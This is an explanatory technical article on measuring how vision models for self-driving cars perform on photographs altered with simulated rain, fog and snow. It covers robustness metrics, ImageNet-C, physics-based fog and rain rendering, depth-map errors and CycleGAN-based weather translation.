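# Testing the robustness of vision models with simulated rain, fog and snow

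## What does a simulated-weather test measure that held-out accuracy does not?

A simulated-weather test compares a vision model's score on labelled photographs with its score on the same photographs after software has added rain, fog, snow or darkness. A vision model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns information about it, such as the positions of the people in it. Developers run these tests mostly on models for cars, whose cameras have to work in all seasons although most labelled driving photographs show clear weather.

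Suppose a company has 10,000 street photographs, all taken on clear days, in which annotators have drawn a box around every pedestrian. The company uses 8,000 of them as a training set for a pedestrian detector. An algorithm adjusts the network's parameters step by step until its boxes match those of the annotators. The other 2,000, chosen at random, are the held-out set, and the detector's score on them is its held-out accuracy. Because the network never received these images during training, a high score is good evidence that it has not just memorised its examples. A customer then wants to use the detector in a rainy city.

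Held-out accuracy estimates how well a model will perform on future photographs from the same source as its training set. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe it as a contract about average performance on data from the training distribution. Rainy photographs lie outside that distribution and the held-out set contains none, so a detector that fails in rain can get exactly the same score as one that copes with it.

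D'Amour and colleagues trained models several times with the same data and design, changing only arbitrary settings such as the random seed, which fixes a network's starting values. The resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores but performed differently on tests with altered or unusual inputs. They explain that a good solution and a fragile one often fit the training data equally well. For example, one pedestrian detector might rely on the outline of the head and legs, and another partly on the sharp shadow that a person casts on dry asphalt. Both cues are present on every clear day, but the shadow disappears in rain.

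### Anticipated, unforeseen and adversarial shifts

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes changes in how the images look (covariate shift), in how often each label occurs (label shift) and in which label is correct for a given image (concept shift). Rain mainly changes how images look, but it probably also changes label frequency slightly, since fewer people walk in the rain. Software that adds rain to a clear-day photograph reproduces only the change in appearance. It does not reduce the number of pedestrians or give them umbrellas.

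The company in the example can identify rain as a shift before it sells anything, so rain is an anticipated shift. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) recommends looking for such shifts before choosing or designing a model. An unforeseen shift is one that nobody identified in advance. *Unadversarial Examples* (2020) treats unforeseen shifts as the harder problem: when the type of shift is fixed, developers can train on data from the anticipated test distribution, but robustness to broad, unforeseen shifts remains an open question.

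The distinction between anticipated and unanticipated shifts is not always sharp, because developers may expect snow but not the strength or form it takes. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) opens with an invented accident in which a fleet of self-driving cars comes to a halt in a snowstorm. The training data had covered common kinds of weather but contained hardly any snowflakes of that size. A useful description of an anticipated shift must therefore include its strength and form as well as its name.

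Michaelis and colleagues also use simulated weather for a different purpose from the company's. The company uses simulated rain to represent real rain. Michaelis and colleagues concede that no one can foresee every condition on the road, so they use a varied set of alterations, which developers must keep out of training, to represent the conditions nobody listed. The same drop in score therefore supports different conclusions depending on why the tester chose the alteration.

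In an adversarial attack, a person or program computes a small change to the image, often too small for people to notice, that makes a model fail. Wang and colleagues point out that effective adversarial noise depends on knowledge of the specific model, while fog and noise occur regardless of the model. Good results in simulated fog are therefore no evidence of safety against an attacker.

### Accuracy and corruption robustness as formulas

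Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, gave the definitions that most later work uses. Write x for an image, y for its correct label, f for the model and D for the training distribution. Held-out accuracy estimates

P(f(x) = y), for random pairs (x, y) from D,

which is the probability that the model gives the correct label. Now let c be a corruption, a fixed image-altering function such as added fog or blur, so that c(x) is the foggy version of the photograph x. Corruption robustness is

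the average over corruptions c of P(f(c(x)) = y), for random pairs (x, y) from D.

The model receives the corrupted image c(x) instead of the original photograph x, but the label y stays the same. Corruption robustness is the model's average accuracy over these corruptions. For adversarial robustness, Hendrycks and Dietterich replace the average with a minimum over small changes tailored to the classifier, which measures the worst case.

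Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy over a list of corruptions, with weights that approximate how often each one occurs in the real world. A classifier might be right on 90% of images in light rain, 70% in heavy rain and 60% in fog. With equal weights, its corruption robustness is 73.3%. In a city where light rain makes up 80% of the bad weather, heavy rain 15% and fog 5%, the same classifier's corruption robustness is 85.5%.

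Benchmarks mostly give each type of corruption equal weight in the summary score. ImageNet-C, the set of altered images that Hendrycks and Dietterich published, does this with fifteen types, none of them rain. Equal weighting is reasonable for ranking models, but the resulting score does not estimate how well a model would perform in any particular city. A developer with local weather records would do better to keep the separate results and reweight them using those records.

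The strength of each effect matters as much as its frequency, but a strength label such as "fog, level 5" means little unless the tester also names the software. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied two published versions of "fog" to the same photographs at severity levels 1 to 5. They compared the altered images with the originals on a learned measure of visual difference, where 0 means no difference. Level 5 scored 0.40 in the first version and 0.69 in the second. At level 1 the order was reversed, with 0.21 in the first and 0.16 in the second.

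### Tasks and their scores

The formulas apply to classification, in which the model gives one label to a whole image. If it labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, its accuracy is 90%. Driving systems also need to perform other tasks, which have their own scores.

In object detection, the model returns a box, a class name and a confidence for each object it finds. To decide which boxes are correct, testers first calculate the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted box and the annotator's box divided by the total area the two cover. If the annotator's box is 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the model's box is the same size but 10 pixels to the right, the shared area is 4,000 pixels, the total area is 6,000, and the IoU is 0.67. The model's box counts as correct if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.75.

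Average precision combines correct boxes, false alarms and misses in one number. The tester ranks the boxes by confidence, notes at each correct box what share of the boxes so far is correct, adds up these shares and divides by the number of real objects. Suppose there are four pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes, which in ranked order are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The shares at the correct boxes are 1, 1 and 0.75, the missed pedestrian adds nothing, and the average precision is 2.75 / 4, or 0.69. The mean over all classes is the mAP. If pedestrians score 0.69 and cars, the only other class, score 0.81, the mAP is 0.75. According to Michaelis and colleagues, the score for the PASCAL VOC dataset uses an IoU threshold of 50%, while the score for COCO, another common dataset, averages over thresholds from 50% to 95%, which is much stricter.

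Retained performance is a model's score on altered images divided by its score on the unaltered ones. Suppose the five boxes are right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong on rainy copies of the same photographs. The average precision for pedestrians falls to 0.42, and the detector's retained performance is about 61%.

The ratio needs the two raw scores next to it. In the 2019 results of Michaelis and colleagues on COCO, averaged over fifteen corruptions, an older detector named Faster R-CNN fell from 36.3 to 18.2 points, and a stronger one, Hybrid Task Cascade, from 50.6 to 32.7. Both lost about 18 points. Yet the first retained 50% and the second 65%, because the second started from a higher score. A reader who has only the percentages would think that corruption took much less from the stronger model. (Two further summary scores, mean corruption error and effective robustness, compare a model with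 a reference model and with the prediction from its own held-out accuracy.)

Pixel labelling, or semantic segmentation, gives every pixel a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The IoU is calculated here from pixels instead of boxes. If 1,000 pixels show pedestrians and the model marks 900 pixels as pedestrian, 700 of them correctly, the IoU for pedestrians is 700 / 1,200, or 0.58. The mIoU is the mean over all classes. If the only other class were road, with an IoU of 0.95, the mIoU would be 0.77.

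In depth estimation, the model estimates a distance for every pixel and is scored by its error, so lower is better. If a car is 20 metres away and the model estimates 23 metres in clear weather, the error is 15%. If it estimates 30 metres in rain, the error is 50%, more than three times as large. Testers usually report such results as a multiple of the original error, and there is no sensible way to say whether a tripled depth error is worse than a 40% loss of mAP.

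All of these scores treat each image separately. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perception Characteristics Distance* that a braking system depends on how far away it can reliably recognise an obstacle. They instead measure the greatest distance at which detection quality exceeds a chosen threshold with a chosen probability. In their tests of one detector, Grounding DINO, this distance was substantially shorter in daytime rain than in clear daylight.

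### Why testers alter existing photographs

*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020) explains that measuring the effect of 100 millimetres of rain an hour with real photographs would require a labelled dataset in which every image shows rain at that rate, and none existed. Most driving images came from clear days, and datasets with bad weather typically recorded only whether it was raining. *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (2024) reports that images tagged "rainy" in the Zenseact Open Dataset, a collection of 100,000 driving images, range from wet ground after a shower to a downpour.

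The gap has narrowed only a little since then. Jiang and colleagues' SensorRainFall dataset has 1,231 labelled images, and the rain in its rainy scenes falls at a controlled rate of 64 mm an hour. But the rain is artificial, the images all come from one test track in Virginia, and the only labelled objects are a red sedan and a dummy pedestrian. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) also covers artificial rain, but its labels are for laser-scanner points, not photographs.

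On a test track, the actual rainfall rate is uncertain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements at the CARISSMA track, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm an hour produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm an hour. A map of the same track in *REHEARSE-3D*, at the 10 mm setting, shows values between 8 and 14 over most of the range and below 2 beyond 80 metres. Natural rain is even harder to use, because nobody can schedule it or repeat it with the same traffic.

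Testers make an altered copy of each labeled photograph, keep the label, and run the model on both versions. In the notation of D'Amour and colleagues, each photograph and its label (x, y) become (T(x), y), where T is the alteration. The street, traffic, camera and time of day are the same in both versions, so if the score falls from 0.69 to 0.42, the alteration caused the fall.

When clear and rainy photographs come from separate collections, a tester cannot attribute a difference in score to rain alone. The rainy photographs may come from motorways with few pedestrians, or from darker months, so road type and light may also affect the score. Comparing the same scene with and without simulated rain avoids this problem and also lets the tester examine single failures. *GSRAIN* (2026), which adds rain to three-dimensional reconstructions of driving scenes, follows one truck through increasing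 rainfall. The detector's confidence drops from 0.63 to 0.41, and at 8.5 mm an hour it labels the truck a car. One truck is little evidence about trucks in general, but differences between scenes cannot explain this result because only the rain changes.

Pairing each altered image with its original establishes that the alteration lowered the score. To draw conclusions about rain, the tester must also assume that the alteration resembles rain in the ways that affect the model's output. Tremblay and colleagues acknowledge that their physical simulation draws streaks and haze but leaves out wet surfaces, reflections and clouds. Such a test could be too mild, because the missing reflections on a wet road may confuse a detector. It could also be too harsh, if the network reacts to some trace of the software that no real camera would record.

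The other assumption, label preservation, is that the original annotation is still correct after the image is altered. Becker and colleagues describe a corruption that clearly violates it. The corruption stretches parts of the image without moving the boxes, so part of the measured loss comes from boxes that no longer match their objects. Added rain streaks don't move objects, so the boxes still match. Dense fog is a harder case because it can hide a distant pedestrian completely. Keeping the label seems right for a safety assessment, since the pedestrian would still be on the road, but the score then includes misses that no detector could avoid using that image alone.

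## How is weather added to a photograph by rules and physics?

Rule-based methods add weather with fixed image operations or physical formulas, without a neural network trained on bad weather. The simplest methods need only the photograph. Convincing fog also requires the distance from the camera to everything in the scene, and the most detailed rain simulation requires the camera's focal length, exposure time and the car's speed as well.

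### Weather as a pattern over the whole image

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying fifteen corruptions, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of animals and everyday objects. This gives 75 altered copies of each photograph. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. The weather group consists of snow, frost, fog and brightness. The nearest thing to rain is "spatter", which imitates rain or mud on the lens. It is one of four extra corruptions that developers may use to check a model while building it.

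The fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way of drawing clouds and mountains in computer graphics. The program starts with a coarse grid of values and sets the middle of each square to the average of its corners plus a random amount. It repeats this on finer and finer grids, with smaller random amounts, until every pixel has a value. This produces a cloudy pattern that differs from image to image.

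The software library yamle contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, which shows how the pattern enters the photograph. Let x be the brightness of a pixel between 0 and 1, p the value of the cloud pattern at that pixel (also between 0 and 1), and c the strength of the fog. If the brightest pixel in the photograph has the value 1, the new brightness is

(x + c·p) / (1 + c).

For images of ordinary size, c is 1.5 at level 1, 2 at level 2, 2.5 at levels 3 and 4, and 3 at level 5. If two neighbouring pixels have brightnesses of 0.2 and 0.6 where p is 0.5, level 1 changes them to 0.38 and 0.54, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.16. At level 5 it shrinks to 0.10. Levels 3 and 4 reduce contrast by the same amount and differ only in the texture of the cloud, which is rougher at level 4.

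The formula does not include distance, so a pedestrian five metres away and a church tower on the horizon lose the same share of their contrast. The random pattern only determines how white each region becomes. A viewer may not notice the mistake in ImageNet, where one object often fills the frame, but it is obvious in a street photograph, where objects are anywhere from a few metres to several hundred metres away.

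Frost and brightness are simpler still. For frost, the program picks one of a handful of pictures of ice crystals, crops it at random and adds it to the photograph. At level 1, the program adds the frost picture at 40% of its brightness to the full-brightness photograph. At level 5, the frost is at 75% and the photograph at 60%. For brightness, the program raises the brightness value of every pixel by a fixed amount, from 0.1 at level 1 to 0.5 at level 5, up to a maximum of 1. At level 5, every pixel that was above half brightness reaches that maximum. The result resembles overexposure, so a developer learns little from it about how a model performs at dusk or night.

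Severity numbers can be misleading. For spatter, the program draws pale turquoise water on the image at levels 1 to 3 and brown mud at levels 4 and 5. A model that does well at level 3 and badly at level 4 may therefore have no difficulty with larger amounts of water.

### Fog that thickens with distance

Fog droplets affect a photograph in two ways. They scatter away part of the light travelling from an object to the camera, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into the camera, which adds a pale veil. The name for this added light is airlight. The standard formula for daytime fog combines the two effects:

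I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d).

I is the brightness of a pixel in fog, J is its brightness in the clear photograph, and A is the brightness of the airlight. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It decreases as the distance d or the attenuation coefficient β increases, and β is larger for thicker fog.

Because β means little to most people, testers usually convert it to a visibility in metres. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) defines visibility as the greatest distance at which t is at least 0.05, or 2.996/β. The value 0.05 reflects human eyesight. A report by the Scripps Institution of Oceanography (1979) defines daytime visibility as the distance at which an observer can make out a black object against the horizon sky, and concludes that the visibilities meteorologists report agree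 well with a contrast threshold of 0.05. By definition, fog reduces visibility to less than one kilometre, so β is at least 0.003 per metre.

With β at 0.02 per metre, visibility is about 150 metres. Suppose a dark coat has a brightness of 60 on a scale from 0 to 255, the wall behind it has a brightness of 100, and the airlight has a brightness of 200. If the coat and wall are both 50 metres away, t is exp(−1), or about 0.37. The coat's brightness becomes 60 × 0.37 + 200 × 0.63, or about 148, and the wall's becomes about 163. The fog makes both much brighter and reduces the difference between them from 40 to about 15. The table gives the same calculation for other distances.

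| Distance | Transmission t | Coat (60 in clear air) | Wall (100 in clear air) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.82 | 85 | 118 | 33 |
| 50 m | 0.37 | 148 | 163 | 15 |
| 100 m | 0.14 | 181 | 186 | 5 |
| 150 m | 0.05 | 193 | 195 | 2 |

The ImageNet-C fog is a special case of this equation. With t = 1/(1 + c), its formula becomes x·t + p·(1 − t), where the cloud pattern p replaces the airlight and every pixel has the same transmission t. At level 1 the transmission is 0.4, which in fog with a visibility of 150 metres is correct only for objects 46 metres away. At level 5 the matching distance is 69 metres. Nearer objects get too much fog and farther ones too little, so a tester cannot use these images to measure the distance at which a detector starts missing pedestrians.

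### Foggy Cityscapes

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool used the distance-based formula to make Foggy Cityscapes from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs in which annotators have labelled the pixels. The foggy versions keep the original labels and use five values of β (0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 per metre), which give visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 metres.

Most of the work was in estimating the distances. The Cityscapes photographs come from a stereo camera, which takes a left and a right image at the same moment. A matching program finds the same point in both images and calculates its depth from the shift between them, because near objects shift more than far ones. Where the program finds no match or a wrong one, the depth map has holes or large errors. To repair it, Sakaridis and colleagues first discard the depth of any pixel whose colour differs too much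 from that of its match in the other image. They then divide the photograph into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and assume that each patch is roughly flat. If at least 60% of a patch has valid depth, they fit a plane to it. Otherwise, they use the plane of a nearby patch of similar colour. Finally, they calculate the transmission and smooth it with a filter that keeps its edges in line with those in the photograph.

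*Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) points out that depth files commonly give the distance from the image plane, measured straight ahead, while fog acts along the whole path of the light. Depth therefore has to be converted to distance from the camera, a step that is easy to overlook. An object with a depth of 50 metres that lies 30 degrees to the side is 57.7 metres from the camera, so with β at 0.02 its transmission is 0.32 instead of 0.37. Without the correction, the fog is too thin towards the edges of a wide-angle image, where pedestrians step off the pavement.

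The formula also needs a value for the airlight, which the program takes from a pixel in the photograph. Sometimes it picks a pixel that is not sky, and some street photographs show no sky. The fog then takes on the brightness of something else, such as a white van.

Sunshine in the original photograph causes a different problem. Most Cityscapes photographs have clear skies, and when Sakaridis and colleagues added fog to them, the sharp shadows and strong contrasts remained, so the results did not look much like real fog. For their high-quality set, they therefore kept only photographs with an overcast sky and a correctly chosen airlight pixel. Of the 3,475 finely labelled images, 550 met both criteria, 498 from the training set and 52 from the validation set. They also added fog to 20,000 coarsely labelled images without applying these criteria. A tester who wants convincing fog in photographs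 that the model has not seen in training has only 52 images, which is very few for uncommon classes such as trains.

The method assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that the airlight is equally bright across the image. Sakaridis and colleagues call uniform density a strong assumption but consider the images good substitutes for photographs of real fog as long as the transmission is accurate. The assumption of uniform airlight is reasonable only by day. At night, headlights and street lamps light up the fog around them, so darkening these images does not produce a suitable test for foggy nights.

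### Fog on photographs without measured distances

ImageNet and most other photo collections come from single cameras and include no depth. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, added fog to such photos by estimating depth with the neural network MiDaS. This is still a rule-based method by the definition above, because the network supplies only the distances and the fog comes from the standard formula. Fog is the only weather effect among the benchmark's twenty corruptions, most of which use the geometry of the scene. Blur from a moving camera, for example, is stronger for near objects than for far ones.

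To test how much estimated depth affects results, Kar and colleagues used Replica, a set of scanned indoor scenes with known depth. They produced 1,280 corrupted images twice, once with the true depth and once with the MiDaS estimate. One model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. Images that were hard in one version were mostly hard in the other, so estimated depth seems good enough for comparing models. It is weaker support for claims such as "this detector works down to a visibility of 150 metres". Replica covers only room-scale distances, while fog on a road matters most at 50 metres and beyond, where depth estimates are usually less accurate.

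The severity levels need similar care. Where ImageNet-C has a direct counterpart, Kar and colleagues used Taskonomy, another collection of indoor scenes, to set the strength at each level so that the altered images were, on average, as similar to the originals as the ImageNet-C versions were. Reducing transmission to 0.4 at the far wall of a room five metres deep requires a β of about 0.18 per metre, or a visibility of 16 metres, which drivers almost never encounter. For road scenes, a tester would do better to choose a visibility and calculate β from it than to reuse the levels.

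### Rain, drop by drop

Rain is harder to simulate than fog because a camera can record single drops. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019) treats distant and near drops separately. Distant drops, each smaller than a pixel, merge into a haze. Nearer drops fall during the exposure and leave streaks. Tremblay and colleagues extended this work in 2020 and applied the method to the driving datasets KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes. The user provides a clear photograph and a rainfall rate in millimetres per hour, and the program adds rain at that rate.

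The first input is again a depth map. For KITTI, Tremblay and colleagues made it by combining the photographs with laser-scanner measurements. For the other two collections, they used a neural network to estimate depth from single photographs. They took care to align the depth map with the outlines in the photograph, but they did not need exact distances.

The program then draws the haze with a formula much like the one for fog. The share of light that reaches the camera through rain is

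exp(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d),

where R is the rainfall rate in millimetres an hour and d is the distance. As in fog, a second term adds scattered daylight, which the program calculates from the estimated strength of the sun. Neither rain paper gives a unit for d, but kilometres fits. If d were in metres, rain of 5 mm an hour would block more than 99.9% of the light from an object only 10 metres away. With d in kilometres, the formula gives the values below. The last column is the visibility of a fog with the same attenuation.

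| Rainfall rate | Light arriving from 100 m | Equivalent fog visibility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm/h | 91% | 3.3 km |
| 25 mm/h | 76% | 1.1 km |
| 50 mm/h | 65% | 700 m |
| 100 mm/h | 51% | 440 m |
| 200 mm/h | 34% | 280 m |

Even in rain of 200 mm an hour, the haze is only about as thick as the second-lightest fog in Foggy Cityscapes. At 5 mm an hour it would not count as fog, so any large loss of performance in simulated light rain must come mainly from the rain streaks.

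The conversion from rainfall to haze is uncertain. Norman Donaldson (2006), in *Earth Sciences and Ecology Question #3743*, an answer on the website science.ca, explains that visibility falls as a power of the rainfall rate, but that the constants vary from study to study. At the same rainfall rate, visibility is higher in rain with many large drops than in rain with small drops. The simulation therefore adds the same amount of haze for every storm of 50 mm an hour, even though real storms at that rate can produce different amounts.

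For the streaks, a particle simulator calculates the position and path of every drop larger than one millimetre, using drop sizes that meteorologists recorded in Ottawa. It needs the camera's exposure time because a drop falling at 10 metres a second covers 2 centimetres in the 2 milliseconds that Tremblay and colleagues used for KITTI, and 5 centimetres in the 5 milliseconds they assumed for nuScenes and Cityscapes. It also needs the car's speed, because a car travelling at 50 km an hour moves 2.8 centimetres towards the drop in 2 milliseconds, which slants the streak. For nuScenes and KITTI sequences, the speed comes from GPS records. For Cityscapes, the program picks a random speed between 0 and 50 km an hour, so the slant of the rain may not match the car's real motion.

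Very few raindrops are drawn as streaks. Tremblay and colleagues calculated that, with a stationary camera like KITTI's, only 1.24% of drops cover a pixel or more at 50 mm of rain an hour, and 0.7% at 5 mm an hour. The program treats the rest as haze.

A falling drop wobbles, which makes the brightness of its streak uneven, and simulating this would take a lot of computing time. The program therefore uses recorded streaks from a database by the computer scientists Garg and Nayar, which holds 20 streaks with 10 wobble patterns each. It picks the streak whose size best matches the simulated drop, chooses one of the ten patterns at random, and warps the streak image so that its ends line up with the start and end of the drop's path in the photograph.

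Next, the program calculates how bright the streak should be. A raindrop acts as a tiny wide-angle lens that gathers light from a field of view of 165 degrees, while an ordinary camera covers about 70 to 100 degrees. Much of the light in a drop therefore comes from parts of the street outside the photograph. Tremblay and colleagues estimate this light by stretching the photograph into a rough sphere of surroundings. They multiply the recorded streak by

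0.94 · F + 0.06 · E,

where F is the average brightness of the part of the sphere that the drop faces and E is the average over the whole sphere. The weights reflect the physics of a water drop, which refracts 94% of the light from its field of view and reflects 6% of the light from all around. If F is 180 and E is 120, the result is about 176. A drop in front of a dark doorway can thus be bright, because it gathers light from the sky, while the same drop in front of a pale sky hardly shows. Photographs of real rain also show streaks mainly against dark backgrounds.

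The estimate of the surroundings is the weakest part of this calculation. When Tremblay and colleagues replaced this estimate with the true light from panoramic photographs, the rain looked similar, although the estimated light was wrong for asymmetrical scenes. According to Halder and colleagues, the program can make streaks too bright or too dark if the photograph shows a lot of sky or none.

Drops close to the lens are out of focus, so the program blurs each streak according to its distance, assuming the camera is focused at 6 metres. With a 6-millimetre lens at an aperture of f/2, a drop one metre away appears on the sensor as a disc about 15 micrometres wide, and a drop half a metre away as a disc about 33 micrometres wide. If the sensor's pixels are 5 micrometres wide, the discs are about three and seven pixels wide.

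The program then blends the streak with the hazy photograph. A drop crosses each pixel in much less time than the exposure lasts, so the background still shows through. If the drop covers a pixel for 0.1 milliseconds of a 2-millisecond exposure, the pixel keeps 95% of its background light and gains a little light from the drop. Many rain effects in photo-editing software instead paint solid white lines, which hide far more of the scene than a real drop does.

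After adding all the drops, the program rescales the brightness of the whole image to restore its original average. This imitates a camera's automatic exposure, which compensates when rain clouds darken a street.

The available rain rates range from drizzle to an extreme storm. Halder and colleagues describe about 10 mm an hour as moderate rain and more than 50 as heavy, and they note that outside the tropics rates above 200 usually last only a few minutes. Both rain papers describe 100 mm an hour as a typical autumn shower, which hardly fits that scale. For most cities, results at 5 to 50 mm an hour are a better guide to ordinary use than those at 100 and 200.

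### Simulated snow

The snow in ImageNet-C is again a pattern over the whole image. According to the code in yamle, the program fills an empty layer with random values, enlarges it so that single values become blobs, and deletes everything below a threshold, leaving the flakes. It blurs them in one direction, within 45 degrees of the vertical, so that they seem to fall. It then whitens the photograph, raising the brightness of a dark grey pixel from 0.30 to 0.43 at level 1 and to 0.59 at level 5. Finally, it adds the layer of flakes twice, the second time upside down.

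All the flakes in a layer have a similar size and direction, whatever their supposed distance, and their size does not increase steadily with severity. For images of ordinary size, the enlargement factors at levels 1 to 5 are 3, 2, 4, 4.5 and 2.5, so the flakes at level 5 start out smaller than those at level 1. To test a model on unusually large flakes, like those in the accident Michaelis and colleagues imagined, a developer would have to vary flake size separately from the number of flakes and the whitening.

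A particle simulation like the one for rain could in principle place snowflakes at their proper distances, but their appearance is harder to simulate. A raindrop is a nearly round lens of clear water, and two percentages describe its brightness well, but flakes differ in shape, tumble as they fall and clump together. Donaldson adds that the relation between precipitation rate and visibility varies even more for snow than for rain, because snow's optical properties are so changeable. A label such as "5 mm of snow an hour" would therefore determine the look of the image much less precisely than the same label for rain.

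### Wet roads, lens drops, spray and lying snow

All these methods draw what is in the air between the camera and the scene, but weather also changes the scene itself. *Artist Directable Real Time Rain Rendering in City Environments* describes an animated street with rippling puddles, splashes, reflections, water streaming off objects and misty halos around lamps. Its makers could add these effects because the street was computer-generated and they controlled every surface and lamp. To add them to a photograph, a program would have to work out which surfaces are asphalt, glass or cloth, and what a wet road would reflect, including headlights outside the frame. The rain program leaves these effects out for this reason, though Halder and colleagues expect better estimates of scene geometry to make more of them possible.

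A wet road can reflect a car's tail lights, hide lane markings under glare and show a pedestrian upside down. A detector that handles streaks and haze without error could still report that reflection as a second person. Tremblay and colleagues tried to include these effects by using a learned image generator to make the scene look wet before their program added the drops.

Tremblay and colleagues describe the rainy photographs in nuScenes as dark and gloomy, with a heavily overcast sky and blurred drops on the lens, but no visible falling rain. Their physical simulation does not reproduce these conditions, because it adds streaks to a clear photograph while keeping its sky and average brightness and leaving the lens dry. Photographs of heavy rain from other cameras do show streaks, so developers should look at rainy images from their own camera before choosing a simulation. If the camera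 is exposed at the back of a car, drops on the lens are likely to be the main problem, and the spatter corruption, though crude, may be closer to the real condition than physically exact streaks.

The methods above also omit spray. A lorry on a wet motorway throws up a cloud of water that can hide the vehicles behind it, even after the rain has stopped. The cloud depends on tyres, speed and the depth of water on the road, so a program cannot derive it from the rainfall rate alone.

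This limitation is more severe for simulated snow, because real snow settles. It covers lane markings, kerbs and the faces of traffic signs, and turns a dark road white. The ImageNet-C program whitens each pixel according to its brightness and colour, so the roof of a car gets no more snow than its doors, and lane markings remain visible. A good score on these images is some evidence about how a model handles the first minutes of a snow shower, but hardly any about how it handles a street where snow has settled overnight.

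### Errors from wrong distances

Distance-based methods can also draw fog at the wrong density if the depth map is inaccurate. If the map makes everything 20% too close, the fog is too thin throughout the image. An image meant to have a visibility of 150 metres then has one of about 187 metres, and the vision model seems more robust than it is. Nobody would notice this by looking at the picture, but a tester can catch it by comparing the depth map with a few known distances, such as those between lane markings.

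Errors at the outlines of objects are easier to see. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands 20 metres from the camera, in front of a building 80 metres away, in fog with β at 0.02. The coat, with a brightness of 60 in clear air, should become 106. If the outline in the depth map is a few pixels off, a strip along the edge of the coat gets the building's fog and becomes 172. This gives the pedestrian a bright rim that no real fog produces. A detector may find the person more easily because of the rim, or may fail to recognise the shape. Either way, the score reflects an error in the depth map.

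Such errors occur in published data. *SynFog* (2024) reports holes and discontinuities in Foggy Cityscapes and attributes them to inaccurate depth. Repairing the depth maps appears to help. Sakaridis and colleagues trained the same network on several versions of their fog and tested it on real foggy photographs. It reached an mIoU of 37.8% with their full repair and 36.2% when they simply filled each hole with the nearest known depth. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) improved the outlines further by using the boundaries between labelled objects, where distance often jumps. Anyone whose test images already have pixel labels can do the same.

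*SynFog* and *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* avoid holes and false rims in the fog by adding it to computer-generated streets, where the exact distance of every pixel is known. But these streets are not photographs, so a model may do worse on them for reasons unrelated to fog. Testers can reduce this difficulty by also running the model on the same streets without fog and comparing the scores.

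A subtler risk of estimating depth from a single photograph is that the depth network can make the same mistakes as the model under test. If it fails to distinguish a pedestrian in dark clothing from a dark wall behind them, it assigns the wall's distance to the pedestrian. The program then adds too much fog over the pedestrian, making someone who was already hard to detect even harder to detect. A tester can look for this error by checking whether the depth map shows a different distance at each labelled box than for the background.

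## How do generative models add weather, and is the altered image still a valid test?

The rain program of Tremblay and colleagues leaves the road dry and the sky bright. A generative method uses a neural network that has learned from many images what a rainy or snowy street looks like and redraws the whole photograph, with puddles, reflections and clouds. This means it can also erase or add a pedestrian, which makes the original labels wrong.

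### Translation without matching pairs

Ideally, a network would learn to add rain from pairs of photographs that show the same street at the same moment, once dry and once wet. Such pairs can't be photographed, because the traffic moves on before the weather changes. CycleGAN, a method that Zhu, Park and colleagues published in 2017, needs only two separate collections, one of clear photographs and one of rainy ones.

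CycleGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two kinds of network in competition. A generator turns a clear photograph into a rainy one, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish these images from real rainy photographs. Whenever the discriminator succeeds, the training algorithm adjusts the generator so that its next images are harder to recognise as artificial. This rewards convincing rain but does nothing to keep the street the same, so the generator could turn every clear photograph into the same picture of some other rainy street.

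CycleGAN counters this with another generator that works in the opposite direction. Let G be the generator that adds rain, F the generator that removes it, x a clear photograph and y a rainy one. The cycle-consistency loss is

average of |F(G(x)) − x| + average of |G(F(y)) − y|,

where the bars stand for the absolute difference in brightness, pixel by pixel. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the clear photograph and 112 after its trip into rain and back, it contributes 12. Training minimises a weighted sum of this loss and the losses from the discriminators, one for each direction.

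The loss penalises a generator that replaces the street, because F cannot restore the original from the result. But the loss never compares the rainy image directly with the clear one. So G can erase a distant pedestrian if it leaves faint traces from which F can rebuild the person, and it can add an object that F has learned to remove.

In 2020, Tremblay and colleagues trained CycleGAN on 19,685 clear and 5,419 rainy photographs from nuScenes, using only frames whose rough weather tags matched historical weather records for the same place and time. The trained generator produced believable wet roads and grey skies, but it also painted the reflection of a pole in the middle of a street that had no pole. Its images were blurry all over, whereas real rain blurs only the distance. Tremblay and colleagues attribute the blur to the training photographs, many of which have out-of-focus drops on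 the lens. Instead of drawing the drops, the network learned to blur the whole scene. A detector that does badly on such images may therefore be reacting to the blur rather than to the effects of real rain.

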